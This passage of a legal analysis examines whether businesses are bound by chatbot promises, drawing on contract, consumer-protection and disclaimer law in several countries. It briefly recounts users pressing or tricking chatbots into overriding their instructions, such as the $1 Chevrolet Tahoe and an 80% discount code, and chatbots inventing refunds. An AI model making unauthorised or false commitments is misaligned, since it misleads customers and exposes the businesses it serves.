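Usually the company says its chatbot made a mistake, and the person who may have known is a human customer. The court can then ask what the customer knew, rather than what a programmer knew. But the majority's other point could hurt the company. If a retailer's chatbot invents a refund, the customer could argue that the retailer wasn't mistaken about the terms, only about whether its system would work properly.

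This argument is weaker than it looks. In *Quoine*, a person had deliberately chosen the price of 10 Bitcoin, but nobody at the retailer chose the £400, and the retailer's written refund rules show what it intended. A shopper who knows those rules is in much the same position as the buyer of the hare skins. Even if a court accepted the argument, the shopper would have to show that the chatbot's promise bound the retailer. A shopper who knows that a refund is an error can't reasonably believe that the chatbot has authority to grant it.

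The majority's test is harder to apply when the customer makes the mistake and the company benefits. Suppose a shopper means to offer £1,000 for the sofa but types £10,000, and the retailer's AI agent accepts. An employee would have noticed the extra zero. But no programmer decided how to treat an offer of £10,000, and the people who trained the language model knew nothing about this retailer's sofas. Gilbert + Tobin note that the Singapore courts treated the trading programs as "mere machines" because they were deterministic, a description that fits language models poorly.

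A court could instead consider what the people running the system knew, which the majority also thought relevant. If the retailer had seen in its logs that the AI agent accepted mistyped offers, and left it running to collect the money, the shopper would have a good case. If the retailer had never checked the logs, the majority's approach might let the retailer keep the extra £9,000. Mance's approach would probably let the shopper set the sale aside, since it depends only on what a person would have realised. It therefore suits language models better, although it comes from a dissent and relies on a power that English courts may not have.

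If the AI agent's records describe the offer as an apparent typing error, a court would also have to decide whether the retailer knew it looked like one. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law on knowledge to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### Unreasonable belief, bargaining and lies

Proving what a customer knew can be difficult, but a company often doesn't need to. Apparent authority, negligent misrepresentation and promissory estoppel all depend partly on what was reasonable, so an honest but gullible customer can still lose.

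A customer can reasonably bargain. Rajah called bargain hunting "perfectly legitimate", and some shops now invite customers to haggle with software. Fortune (2024) reports that a start-up had sold its negotiating chatbot, Nibble, to more than 200 sellers of jewellery, furniture and car parts. When one of those chatbots agrees to a small discount, it is working as the seller intended. If a shop hasn't invited haggling, a customer who has to push repeatedly for an answer has more reason to doubt that the shop stands behind it. The Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer provoked by a slanted question.

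If a customer lies to the chatbot to qualify for a discount, the company can generally set the contract aside for fraudulent misrepresentation, however small the discount. This should be true even if only a program read the lie. In criminal cases, England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, so a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that no person was deceived. The same argument should fail in a contract claim, because a customer who says that the chatbot's promise was the company's own can hardly deny that a lie told to the chatbot was told to the company.

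Some customers tell no lies but deliberately word their messages to make the chatbot ignore its instructions. A customer who does this presumably knows that the company doesn't want to make the promise. That knowledge is enough for unilateral mistake, though the conduct is probably not fraud.

### The $1 car

In December 2023, people discovered that the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website would answer questions unrelated to buying a car. Screenshots spread online, and others came to play with it. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV with a list price of at least $60,000, for a dollar. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, the chatbot added that this was "a legally binding offer". The dealer got rid of the chatbot, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. No court ruled on the deal.

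A press report in the AI Incident Database says that the deal was not legally binding, which is almost certainly right. No reasonable person would think that a dealer was seriously selling a new SUV for a dollar, or that a soft-drink company would hand over a Harrier jet, as in the earlier case. Even if the words amounted to an offer, Bakke must have known that the dealer didn't intend it. The chatbot's statement that the offer was binding doesn't change this, because an agent can't create its own authority by claiming to have it. The Decoder reports that some users also lied to the chatbot about who they were, which would have given the dealer a fraud defence against them.

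### The 80% discount code

A small British online shop had a more difficult dispute, which also produced no judgment. The facts come only from the owner's post on a Reddit legal advice forum on 6 February 2026, and the customer might tell the story differently.

The shop's chatbot was there to help visitors navigate the website and to take orders or contact details. dev.ua, which reported the post, writes that a customer persuaded the chatbot to give a 25% discount and then to raise it to 80%. According to Hinojosa, this took about an hour. The chatbot produced a discount code, but the website rejected it at checkout. The customer then paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

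There may not have been a contract at all. The customer's order was probably an offer to buy at the reduced price, and the shop may not have accepted it just by taking a deposit. An automatic order confirmation would help the customer's case, as the confirmations would have helped the printer buyers if those buyers had been honest.

If there was a contract, the customer could argue that the shop let the chatbot take orders, that the code looked official and that other shops use chatbots to haggle. This argument might well have succeeded for a 25% discount, but it is much less convincing for 80% off a large order after an hour of pressing the chatbot. The code's rejection weakens the argument further, because it was a clear sign that the shop's system didn't recognise the discount. The customer could have asked a person at the shop before paying.

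English law is less clear than Singapore's about whether the customer must actually have known of the error. In a 1996 English case that Singapore's High Court quoted, the judge, Mance, said it was enough that the other side ought reasonably to have known of the mistake, provided there was some real reason to suspect one. The rejected code might count as such a reason. But the owner could probably win without relying on mistake, by arguing that the customer could not reasonably have believed the chatbot had authority to give 80% off. Even Hinojosa, who wants courts to hold businesses to their chatbots' promises, thinks this customer's conduct makes the case more straightforward.

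The choice of claim would also affect the damages. If the full price was £8,000 and the goods were worth that much, the customer's expectation loss would be £6,400. The reliance loss was probably close to zero, because the owner returned the deposit.

The chat log would be the most important evidence. Digilandmall had to use its buyers' messages to one another to prove what they were thinking. A company with a chatbot can keep a complete record of what the customer told the chatbot, which may show when an ordinary request for a discount became an attempt to exploit an error.

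### From 10% off to a $1 car

The table shows how the defences might apply as a chatbot's promise becomes harder to believe. It assumes that the customer did not lie, because fraud can defeat even a claim to a 10% discount.

| What the chatbot promises | Is the company likely to be bound? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% off a £1,000 sofa | Yes | None, unless the customer knew of the error |
| £400 back on the same sofa | Probably | Unilateral mistake, but only if the customer knew the real rule |
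| 80% off a large order, after an hour of pressing | Probably not | Unreasonable belief in the chatbot's authority, and unilateral mistake if the log shows knowledge |
| 98% off, as with the printers | Very unlikely | Unilateral mistake, because a court can infer knowledge from the price |
| A new SUV for $1 | No | No reasonable person would take the offer seriously |

The second row resembles the dispute in *Moffatt*, where the refund would have cut the price of the flights by about 40%. Air Canada never suggested that the discount was too good to be true, and that would have been hard to argue because it did sell tickets at the lower price.

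These percentages are only a rough guide, because a reasonable customer also considers what is being sold and in what quantity. One sofa at 80% off could be a clearance bargain, but a hundred at that price should make a buyer suspicious. Customers also know the usual price of some things better than others. Most people know that an SUV costs far more than a dollar, but few could say what an airline normally charges for changing a ticket. The company's own habits matter too, so a shop that often advertises 70% off will struggle to persuade a judge that nobody could have believed its chatbot's offer of 80%.

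## What does consumer-protection law add?

The defences in the last section depend mostly on what one customer knew, believed or did. In consumer-protection law, the main question is whether a business practice is likely to mislead an average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. Nobody has to prove that there was a contract or that the chatbot had authority. Regulators can bring a case, and in many countries consumer groups can too.

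A regulator may therefore be able to act even when a customer's own claim would fail. Suppose the retailer's chatbot promises £400 back to a shopper who has read the real refund rules and knows the answer is wrong. That shopper probably can't enforce the promise, but a regulator could still act because other shoppers might believe it.

### The EU's test

The main EU rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states have written into their own law. It defines a commercial practice as "any act, omission, course of conduct or representation" by a trader, including advertising, that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. "Trader" includes anyone acting on the trader's behalf. The rules apply before, during and after a sale, so they cover a chatbot's first mention of a refund the day after the purchase. They don't protect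 people buying for a business.

Under Article 6, a practice is a misleading action if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains false information, or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, about one of a list of subjects. These include the price, the existence of a "specific price advantage", the extent of the trader's commitments and the consumer's rights.
2. It leads the average consumer to a different "transactional decision", or is likely to do so.

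In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the EU's highest court confirmed that false information makes a commercial practice misleading only if it is also likely to cause consumers to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. A chatbot's mistake about the year the retailer was founded probably wouldn't affect anyone's decision to buy a sofa. But the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines transactional decisions broadly, including decisions about whether to keep a product or use a contractual right. A shopper who doesn't return a sofa because of the chatbot's answer has therefore made one.

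Under consumer-protection law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The directive says that this standard is "not a statistical test", so judges can decide how such a person would react without a survey. The Hamm judges did so in the Aesthetify case, explaining in the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW that they belonged to the relevant public themselves.

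The invented sofa refund fits Article 6 well because it is false information about a price advantage, and £400 is enough to change most people's decision. If the retailer paid the £400 to everyone who received the promise, it could argue that the information turned out to be true. That gives a company more reason to honour a mistaken promise than if it considered only the customers likely to sue.

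### One wrong answer to one customer

Consumer law can apply even to an isolated error, as the CJEU's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015) shows. In 2010 a Hungarian customer, Szabó, wanted to cancel his cable television and asked the company, UPC, what period its latest invoice covered. UPC told him it ran until 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. Szabó cancelled from the February date so that his contract would end when his prepaid service did. UPC then billed him another 5,243 forints, about €20, and he had to pay two providers for the same period.

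The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court set the fine aside. The court said that someone had typed a 2 instead of a 1, that the mistake affected only one customer, and that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere. A company whose chatbot made a mistake would probably use much the same arguments.

Hungary's Supreme Court referred the case to the CJEU, which rejected all of these arguments. The directive sets no minimum number of affected customers, and a minimum would force a consumer to find other victims, which is extremely difficult in practice. The court found it irrelevant that UPC had not meant to mislead anyone and that the extra cost was small. It also didn't matter that Szabó could have found the correct information himself, because consumers generally know less than the companies they deal with. Once a practice meets the test for a misleading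 action, the authority doesn't have to show separately that the company fell short of professional standards of care.

This rule is much stricter than negligent misrepresentation. A company can test its chatbot thoroughly and still break the rule with one false answer. The care it took matters more when an authority chooses the penalty, which must be proportionate. The court said the authority could consider how often the practice occurred, whether it was intentional and how much harm it did.

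UPC did not involve a chatbot, so a company could still argue that a chatbot's answer is not the company's own conduct. The Hamm court rejected that argument and said that its reading fitted the directive's definition of a commercial practice, but the appeal could change that ruling.

The directive is less likely to help a customer who spent an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount. A reasonably circumspect consumer would probably not believe such an offer, and few other customers would receive it.

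### The UK's rules and the CMA's guidance

Britain's previous rules on unfair practices implemented the EU directive. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced them on 6 April 2025, according to Bromley Council's advice to traders. The new test is similar but covers more subjects. According to Kangs Solicitors, a misleading action can involve false information about a product, a trader or "any other matter relevant to a transactional decision". The firm adds that the Act's reference to "an act or omission" supports earlier British rulings that a single act can be an unlawful practice.

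The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) also treats the average consumer as not knowing anything a trader has concealed, even if they might have learned it from another source. A retailer that hid its real refund rule could not argue that shoppers might have read about it on a consumer forum.

The larger change is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now impose fines directly, and Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that the maximum of 10% of global turnover applies to misleading practices. A retailer with a turnover of £50 million could be fined up to £5 million. The retailer in the earlier example owed £4 million in contract to 10,000 sofa buyers, but few people would go to court over £400. The possible fine may worry the company more than the refunds do.

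The CMA published its guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026. It isn't legally binding, but RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* describes it as a useful starting point for understanding what the authority will expect when it enforces the Act. The guidance holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, and sets out four steps:

- Tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions.
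- Train and test the AI agent so that it respects customers' legal rights and the terms of their contracts.
- Monitor its performance, with a person checking that its decisions are correct.
- Fix problems quickly, especially if the AI agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

In the guidance's refund example, the business has to build into the AI agent both the law on faulty goods and customers who change their minds, and any promises in its own terms, such as a longer returns period. The reviewer should check that the agent's decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. As an example of a problem, the guidance describes an agent that sometimes ignores the longer returns period and so refuses refunds the business owes.

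The sofa chatbot makes the opposite mistake, offering a refund that doesn't exist. The Competition and Markets Authority covers this more briefly in its guidance, using an example about customer queries. It says a business must answer accurately when customers ask about prices, products and rights. If the AI agent keeps getting these wrong, the business should promptly change its prompts and workflows.

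The guidance does not cover whether the business must keep promises its AI agent has already made. Even with regular review, some mistakes will reach customers before anyone notices. If the retailer reads its chat logs every Friday, a chatbot that invents a refund on Monday could promise it to shoppers for four days. The retailer might satisfy the CMA by correcting the chatbot on Friday and still owe those shoppers £400 each in contract.

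### When a statement about a service becomes a contract term

Section 50 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* helps British consumers more directly when they buy services. What the trader tells them about itself or the service becomes a contract term if they take it into account.

The statement doesn't have to sound like a promise, and the consumer doesn't have to give anything extra in return for it. Suppose a customer has booked a company to clean her sofa. Its chatbot tells her that she can cancel free of charge until the morning of the appointment, so she keeps the booking. Under the traditional rule, she might have no contractual right to cancel for free, because she gave nothing new in return. Under section 50, the chatbot's answer becomes a term of the contract because she relied on it when making a later decision about the service.

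The section has two limits. The statement is subject to any qualification the trader gave the consumer, orally or in writing, "on the same occasion". The trader can also change the statement later, but only if the consumer expressly agrees, so the cleaning company can't cancel the chatbot's promise just by emailing the customer the next day to say it was a mistake.

The first limit could be hard to apply to chatbots. A British train company's chatbot might repeat Air Canada's mistake by telling a passenger that she can claim a reduced fare after travelling, while linking to a page that states the opposite rule. The company would say that the page qualified the answer on the same occasion. The passenger could reply that she never opened the page, and that it contradicts the answer instead of qualifying it. Her argument seems stronger, but a short correction directly under the answer would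 be much harder for her to dismiss.

If the passenger wins on this point, she doesn't have to prove that the train company was careless, whereas Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada was. She still has to show that the chatbot's statement was made "by or on behalf of" the company. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of chatbots on business websites suggests that a court would probably accept this.

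Under the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, remedies for services include repeat performance and a price reduction. A separate section of the Act covers liability that a trader can't exclude or restrict. The customer can also claim ordinary contract damages, so the expectation measure is available.

### The FTC and state law

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A definite but false promise of £400 back would seem to meet this test as easily as it meets the European one.

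The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over what a deployer's chatbot told a customer. Its AI cases have mostly concerned companies' marketing claims about AI products. In a 2024 case, DoNotPay had advertised its AI chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. According to VentureBeat, the FTC found that the company had not tested whether the chatbot's legal advice matched a lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell customers about the service's limitations. DLA Piper (2026) counted three more cases about deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026.

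One of those three did involve refunds. It was against Air AI, which sold an AI customer-service product, mostly to small businesses. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company falsely promised high earnings and guaranteed refunds, and that some customers lost as much as $250,000. CFO Dive reports a further allegation that Air AI refused refunds to customers who met its conditions. Under a settlement reported in Law360's *FTC, AirAI Entities Reach Agreement Over Misrepresentation Claims* (2026), the company agreed to stop making the deceptive earnings claims and to stop promising refunds.

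The Air AI case shows that the FTC regards a false refund guarantee as deceptive. But the FTC accused Air AI itself of making the promises, whereas nobody at the furniture retailer planned the £400. The deception test doesn't require intent, so this difference shouldn't prevent a case, but it may make one less likely because the FTC has to choose its targets. In a statement quoted by DLA Piper, the FTC said it was targeting "fraudsters and other unscrupulous actors" who make false claims about their use of AI. A retailer that quickly corrects an honest error doesn't fit that description.

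Customers can't sue under section 5 themselves, but the states have their own laws against deceptive practices. Most of these laws let consumers sue, sometimes for more than they lost, though they vary a good deal in what a customer must prove and can recover. For an American sofa buyer, state laws are probably more useful than the federal Act.

### California's right to reach a person

California has tried instead to help customers get past the chatbot. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that a new state law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

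*AB 1609* (CalMatters, 2026) requires a company to give customers a simple way to ask for a human during its regular business hours. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. An early version of the bill would have required a connection within five minutes. The company must also try to keep each later wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. The law has several exceptions, including one for hospitals' communications about health care.

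A company may not claim that its chatbot is human, and must clearly disclose that it isn't if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. A large retailer could therefore break the law by using "Emma, Senior Sales Manager", the AI agent from an earlier example, shown with a photograph of a woman at a desk.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law gives customers no right to sue, and it doesn't require the chatbot's answers to be correct. It could still affect disputes about promises, because a customer who doubts an offer will have an easier way to check it. A company might then argue that it was unreasonable to rely on a surprising offer without asking a person. That argument has some force when the chatbot offers 80% off a large order, but much less when it answers an ordinary question about refunds, since the company put the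 chatbot there so that customers wouldn't have to ask its staff.

### Does the customer get the promised price?

Much of this law stops a misleading practice without giving the customer what the chatbot promised. The Hungarian authority's fine was about five times Szabó's bill, but the judgment records no payment to him. Article 3 of the directive does not affect contract law, so a court can find that the retailer misled shoppers about a £400 refund without making the refund part of the sales contract.

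The EU has partly filled this gap. A 2019 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, requires member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. Each country can set its own conditions for these remedies. Germany, for example, allows damages only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, but consumer associations there can obtain an injunction without proving either.

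Even with these remedies, the sofa buyer may not receive £400. Compensation for the harm might be only the £100 they lost by giving up the rival's offer. If they ended the contract, they would get back their £1,000 but have to return the sofa, and the rival's £900 offer is no longer available. A price reduction could in principle be £400, but the amendment doesn't say how to calculate it.

Britain's 2014 rules on individual redress are more precise but no better suited to enforcing a promised refund. They allow some misled consumers to undo a purchase or claim a discount of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on how serious the misleading practice was. If a chatbot promised a £400 refund on a £1,000 sofa, the closest discounts would be £250 and £500. To get exactly £400, the buyer would have to show that the refund was a term of the sale.

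## Can a company disclaim what its chatbot says?

A retailer that doesn't want to owe anyone £400 can try to deal with the problem in advance. Companies usually do this in one of three ways, and people tend to call all of them disclaimers:

- An **authority notice** tells customers what the chatbot can't do, such as "This assistant cannot agree prices."
- An **accuracy warning** tells customers that its answers may be wrong.
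- A **liability term** is a clause in the contract of sale under which the company doesn't have to honour the chatbot's statements, or pay for any harm they cause.

An authority notice can stop the customer from reasonably believing that the chatbot has the power to make a promise. An accuracy warning makes it less reasonable to act on an answer without checking it. A liability term is meant to remove a claim the customer would otherwise have, and the law restricts it much more heavily than the other two, especially in consumer contracts.

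### Telling customers what the chatbot can't do

Apparent authority depends on what the company has led customers to believe, so the company can limit it. In an English case from 1974, *Overbrooke Estates v. Glencombe Properties*, the conditions of an auction stated that the auctioneers had no authority to make representations about the property. The auctioneers told a buyer that the local council had no plans for it. The buyer later learned otherwise and tried to get out of the purchase. The judge held that a seller may publicly limit its agents' authority. He treated the condition as a limit of this kind rather than an exclusion of liability, so it did not have to pass the legal test for exclusions.

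A notice reading "This assistant cannot agree discounts or refunds" could protect the retailer in the same way, but only if customers see it before they rely on a promise. A line above the box where they type would normally be enough. The same words in the website's terms of use would give little protection, because few shoppers read those before asking a question. The notice also has to be specific. A shopper who reads "Some requests may need a member of staff" can't tell whether a £400 refund is one of them.

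The company's conduct also has to match the notice. If the chat window has a button that issues refunds, or the retailer has paid several refunds that the chatbot promised, customers have good reason to think the notice is out of date. A company could easily create this mismatch by upgrading a chatbot to an AI agent that can issue refunds but leaving the old notice in place.

Even a clear notice may not cover what the chatbot says about the retailer's existing offers. If it writes "Everyone who buys this sofa gets £400 back", the shopper only has to believe that it is a reliable source on those offers, not that it can agree refunds. The bank manager in *First Energy* could not approve a loan, but the bank was still bound when he reported that it had approved one. To cover such statements, the retailer would need to tell shoppers where to find its genuine offers.

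It is also uncertain how far *Overbrooke* applies to software, because an auctioneer is a separate person whose authority the seller can limit. If a court treats what the chatbot says as the company's own statements, the notice would look like the company saying that some of its own statements don't count. The notice would still help, because a reasonable shopper would read it together with the promise.

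### Warning customers that answers may be wrong

An accuracy warning matters most in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, where the customer's reliance must be reasonable. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought a provider was less likely to be responsible for a chatbot's statement if the provider clearly presents the output as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed it. The provider may still be making implied representations about how it developed and tested the tool.

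In *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) advise organisations to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI, that its output may be inaccurate, and that any views it expresses are not the organisation's own. The last point doesn't fit a retailer's help chat very well, because shoppers use the chat to learn the retailer's own rules.

The Competition and Markets Authority also tells businesses not to overstate what their AI can do. Suppose the retailer titles its chat "Instant answers about your refund" and adds underneath, in small grey type, that the answers may be wrong. A court could reasonably find that most customers would act on the title.

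A general warning also doesn't help customers decide which answers to check, because it applies equally to all of them. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct refund rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust the linked page over the chatbot. A more precise warning could give one: "If this answer differs from our refund page, the page is correct." If this appeared directly below the answer with a link, a customer who saw it and didn't follow the link would struggle to show that they reasonably relied on the answer. The Hamm court's finding that consumers trust computer-generated answers would also help that customer less, because the company would have told them which source to trust.

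Accuracy warnings are less useful against a contract claim. "Answers may be wrong" gives a shopper reason to doubt the chatbot's description of the sofa's frame, but less reason to doubt that "you will get £400 back" is a commitment, since the retailer can make that statement true by paying. The warning is some evidence of what a reasonable shopper would have understood, but it may not be enough to defeat the claim.

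British law also prevents companies from treating a warning as consent. Under section 65 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a consumer does not accept the risk of a trader's negligence merely by knowing about a notice that tries to exclude liability for it. The *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* has a similar rule for business customers.

For services, the timing of a warning can decide the case, because section 50 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* lets a trader qualify an otherwise binding statement on the same occasion. The Act's official notes explain that this stops consumers from relying on information that the trader "clearly qualified" when giving it. But under section 57, a trader cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability for binding statements. A sofa-cleaning company can therefore put a clear correction beside its chatbot's answer, but it can't leave the answer uncorrected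 and disclaim it in its terms and conditions.

### Removing liability in the contract

A liability term has no effect unless it becomes part of the contract, and the car park company's term in *Thornton* did not. Online shops usually avoid this problem by asking customers to tick a box accepting the terms before they pay.

There are three common versions:

- An entire agreement clause provides that the written terms are the whole contract. The retailer would argue that the £400 refund is not in them and so is not a term of the sale.
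- In a no-reliance clause, the customer declares that they have not relied on anything outside the written terms. This is mainly a defence to misrepresentation claims.
- An exclusion clause removes or caps the compensation that the company would otherwise owe.

All three fit badly with a help chat, because the retailer invites shoppers to ask the chatbot about a purchase and then has them agree at checkout that its answers have no legal effect. Courts are more willing to enforce such a term against a business customer, who can be expected to read a contract and may have negotiated it, than against a consumer.

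### Consumer contracts in the EU and the UK

The Unfair Terms Directive (*Council Directive 93/13/EEC*, 1993) treats a term in a consumer contract as unfair if it goes against good faith and significantly unbalances the parties' rights and duties in the company's favour. The test covers terms that the parties did not negotiate individually, which includes almost everything in an online shop's terms and conditions. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force.

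An annex lists terms that may be unfair. Point 1(n) covers terms "limiting the seller's or supplier's obligation to respect commitments undertaken by his agents" and terms that make the seller's commitments "subject to compliance with a particular formality". The British version, in Schedule 2 to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, is almost identical. A clause stating that the retailer need not honour its chatbot's promises looks like the first kind of term, and one stating that no promise counts until a manager confirms it by email looks like the second.

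The retailer's best reply is that, for the reasons discussed earlier, a chatbot is not an agent, but this would not help it much. The words about formalities don't mention agents, so they would apply even if the promise were the retailer's own. The list is also expressly non-exhaustive, so a court can find other terms unfair. And if the chatbot isn't an agent because its words are the retailer's own, the clause lets the retailer break its own promises, which is hardly fairer than letting it break promises made by an agent.

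The retailer's better argument is that the list is only indicative, so a term on it is not automatically unfair. A court considers all the circumstances at the time of the contract. Suppose the checkout page summarizes the price and every discount and refund, and asks, "Please check that everything you were promised is here before you pay." A shopper who was promised a refund but doesn't see it can ask about it or leave. That is much fairer than a clause on page nine, though it still leaves the customer partly responsible for catching the chatbot's errors.

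The CMA's guidance *Unfair contract terms* (July 2026) gives an example close to the chatbot problem, in which a seller's terms make any error in a quotation, price list or other document "subject to correction without any liability". The CMA considers this unlikely to be fair, but thinks a right to correct errors is more likely to be fair if the correction does not materially affect the subject matter, the price or the parties' rights. Taking away a £400 refund on a £1,000 sofa plainly affects the price.

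The CMA also objects to terms that make consumers bear a risk the trader is better able to bear, and the risk that a retailer's chatbot will invent a refund is one of these. According to Lewis Silkin's *The CMA's new draft guidance on unfair terms* (2026), a broad disclaimer such as "as far as the law permits" may also be unfair. Even before retailers used chatbots, *UTCCRs explained*, an official guide to Britain's earlier regulations, listed "Denying liability for statements made by agents or employees" among terms that might be unfair.

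The directive applies only to contract terms, but the British Act also covers notices, which it defines widely enough to include a line under a chat window. The list of suspect terms does not formally apply to notices, but the CMA says it can still illustrate how a notice might be unfair. A British retailer therefore gains little by moving an exclusion from its contract to its website. A truthful authority notice should usually pass the fairness test, because it tells customers the limits of the chatbot's authority before they rely on what it says.

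A consumer may not need a lawyer to benefit from these rules, because a British court must consider whether a contract term is fair even if neither side raises the point, as long as it has enough information. The CMA can also fine companies for unfair terms, up to 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher (Lewis Silkin, *CMA's new unfair contract terms guidance is here*, 2026). A badly drafted disclaimer could therefore cost a company more than honouring the chatbot's promises.

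Section 305b of the German Civil Code may also help customers, because it gives individually agreed terms priority over standard terms. A shopper could argue that the chatbot's £400 promise was an individual agreement and so overrides any standard clause denying it. This argument works only if the chatbot can make an agreement for the retailer.

### Business customers in England

Suppose a hotel buys 40 of the £1,000 sofas after the chatbot promises £400 back on each. The hotel has signed the retailer's standard contract, which includes an entire agreement clause and a no-reliance clause. The facts are otherwise the same as for the individual shopper, so the expectation loss is £16,000 and the reliance loss is £4,000.

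English courts generally enforce entire agreement clauses between businesses. The hotel would therefore probably fail to show that the refund was a term of the contract, and would lose its claim to the £16,000.

The no-reliance clause is less secure. Under section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a term that excludes or restricts liability for a misrepresentation made before the contract has no effect unless the company proves that the term is reasonable. (Since 2015 this section has not applied to consumer contracts, which come under the fairness test instead.) Companies have argued that the section doesn't cover a no-reliance clause because the clause just records that the customer relied on nothing, so there was never any liability to exclude.

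The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *First Tower Trustees v. CDS* (2018). A landlord told the future tenants of a warehouse that it knew of no environmental problems, then learned about asbestos and did not correct its answer, according to Estates Gazette's *An exclusion of liability in a lease failed the test of reasonableness*. The lease contained a no-reliance clause. Estates Gazette reports that Lord Justice Leggatt said the clause had to be reasonable because it tried to exclude a liability that would otherwise exist. The courts found it unreasonable, since it would have made the landlord's answers to the tenants' questions worthless.

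A help chat also answers questions before a sale, so the hotel could use the same reasoning to recover its £4,000. The retailer would reply that a landlord's formal answers to a tenant's enquiries are more serious than a chatbot's. Courts judge whether a clause is reasonable by what the parties knew, or ought to have known, when they made the contract. The clause is easier to defend if the hotel had professional buyers who could have confirmed a £16,000 refund with a salesperson, and harder if the retailer already knew that its chatbot invented refunds.

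### The United States

American law makes it easier for merchants to disclaim what their chatbots say, mainly because of the parol evidence rule. When the parties have put their final agreement in writing, neither can use an earlier promise to contradict it. For sales of goods, the rule is in section 2-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code. A party may still prove additional terms that are consistent with the writing, unless the court finds that the parties meant the writing to be complete. Companies include entire agreement clauses, often called merger clauses in the United States, to show that the parties meant the writing to be complete.

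If the order page just lists the sofa at $1,000, the shopper can argue that a later $400 refund is consistent with that price, while the retailer would say the refund contradicts it. A merger clause makes the retailer's case much stronger, because the court may then exclude even consistent additions.

Section 2-202 bars evidence of any agreement made before the final writing, but it bars evidence of an agreement made at the same time only if that agreement was oral. A chat log is written, so if the shopper chatted and ordered in one sitting, they could also argue that the chat and the order page together make up the contract. The retailer would answer that the chat came first, even if only by a few minutes. The rule does not cover promises the chatbot makes after the sale, and it generally doesn't prevent a customer from proving fraud.

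If the chatbot writes that the sofa's frame is solid oak, the statement can become an express warranty. Under section 2-316, a general clause disclaiming all warranties has no effect to the extent that it can't reasonably be reconciled with that statement. But this protection is subject to section 2-202, so a merger clause may prevent the buyer from relying on the statement. The $400 promise is probably not a warranty, since it concerns the price rather than the sofa.

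A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. Most courts look for some unfairness both in how the company obtained the customer's agreement, such as small print or a lack of choice, and in the term itself. A hidden clause that cancels whatever the chatbot promised has elements of both, but merger clauses are so common that many judges would hesitate to call an ordinary one unconscionable.

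The Restatement of Consumer Contracts, which the American Law Institute approved in 2022, would help consumers more. Under its version of the parol evidence rule, a standard term that contradicts a business's earlier promise does not cancel the promise. A court that followed this rule would probably let the sofa buyer prove the refund promise despite the merger clause. Courts don't have to follow the Restatement, so the result may depend on the state.

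### Laws against blaming the machine

Some American states have considered whether a company can blame the AI system itself, rather than rely on a notice or a contract. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies when someone sues a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed them. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

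The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Aesthetify, the German cosmetic company, argued that its chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen its errors. If AB 316 applied, it would bar only the first defence. Aesthetify could also try to shift some of the blame to the contractor that built the chatbot.

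AB 316 doesn't mention disclaimers, so a retailer can still argue that a notice made the customer's reliance unreasonable. It is also unclear whether the law covers a broken promise. An unpaid refund is a loss, but the statute refers to "harm" and appears next to California's general rule on negligence. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes the bill's sponsor on children whom AI had "coaxed" into self-harm. AB 316 probably matters more to a negligent misrepresentation claim than to a contract claim.

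Utah's earlier Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, bars a company accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws from defending itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. The legislature later extended the Act to July 2027. Like AB 316, the Act removes a defense but doesn't make the chatbot's promise a contract term.

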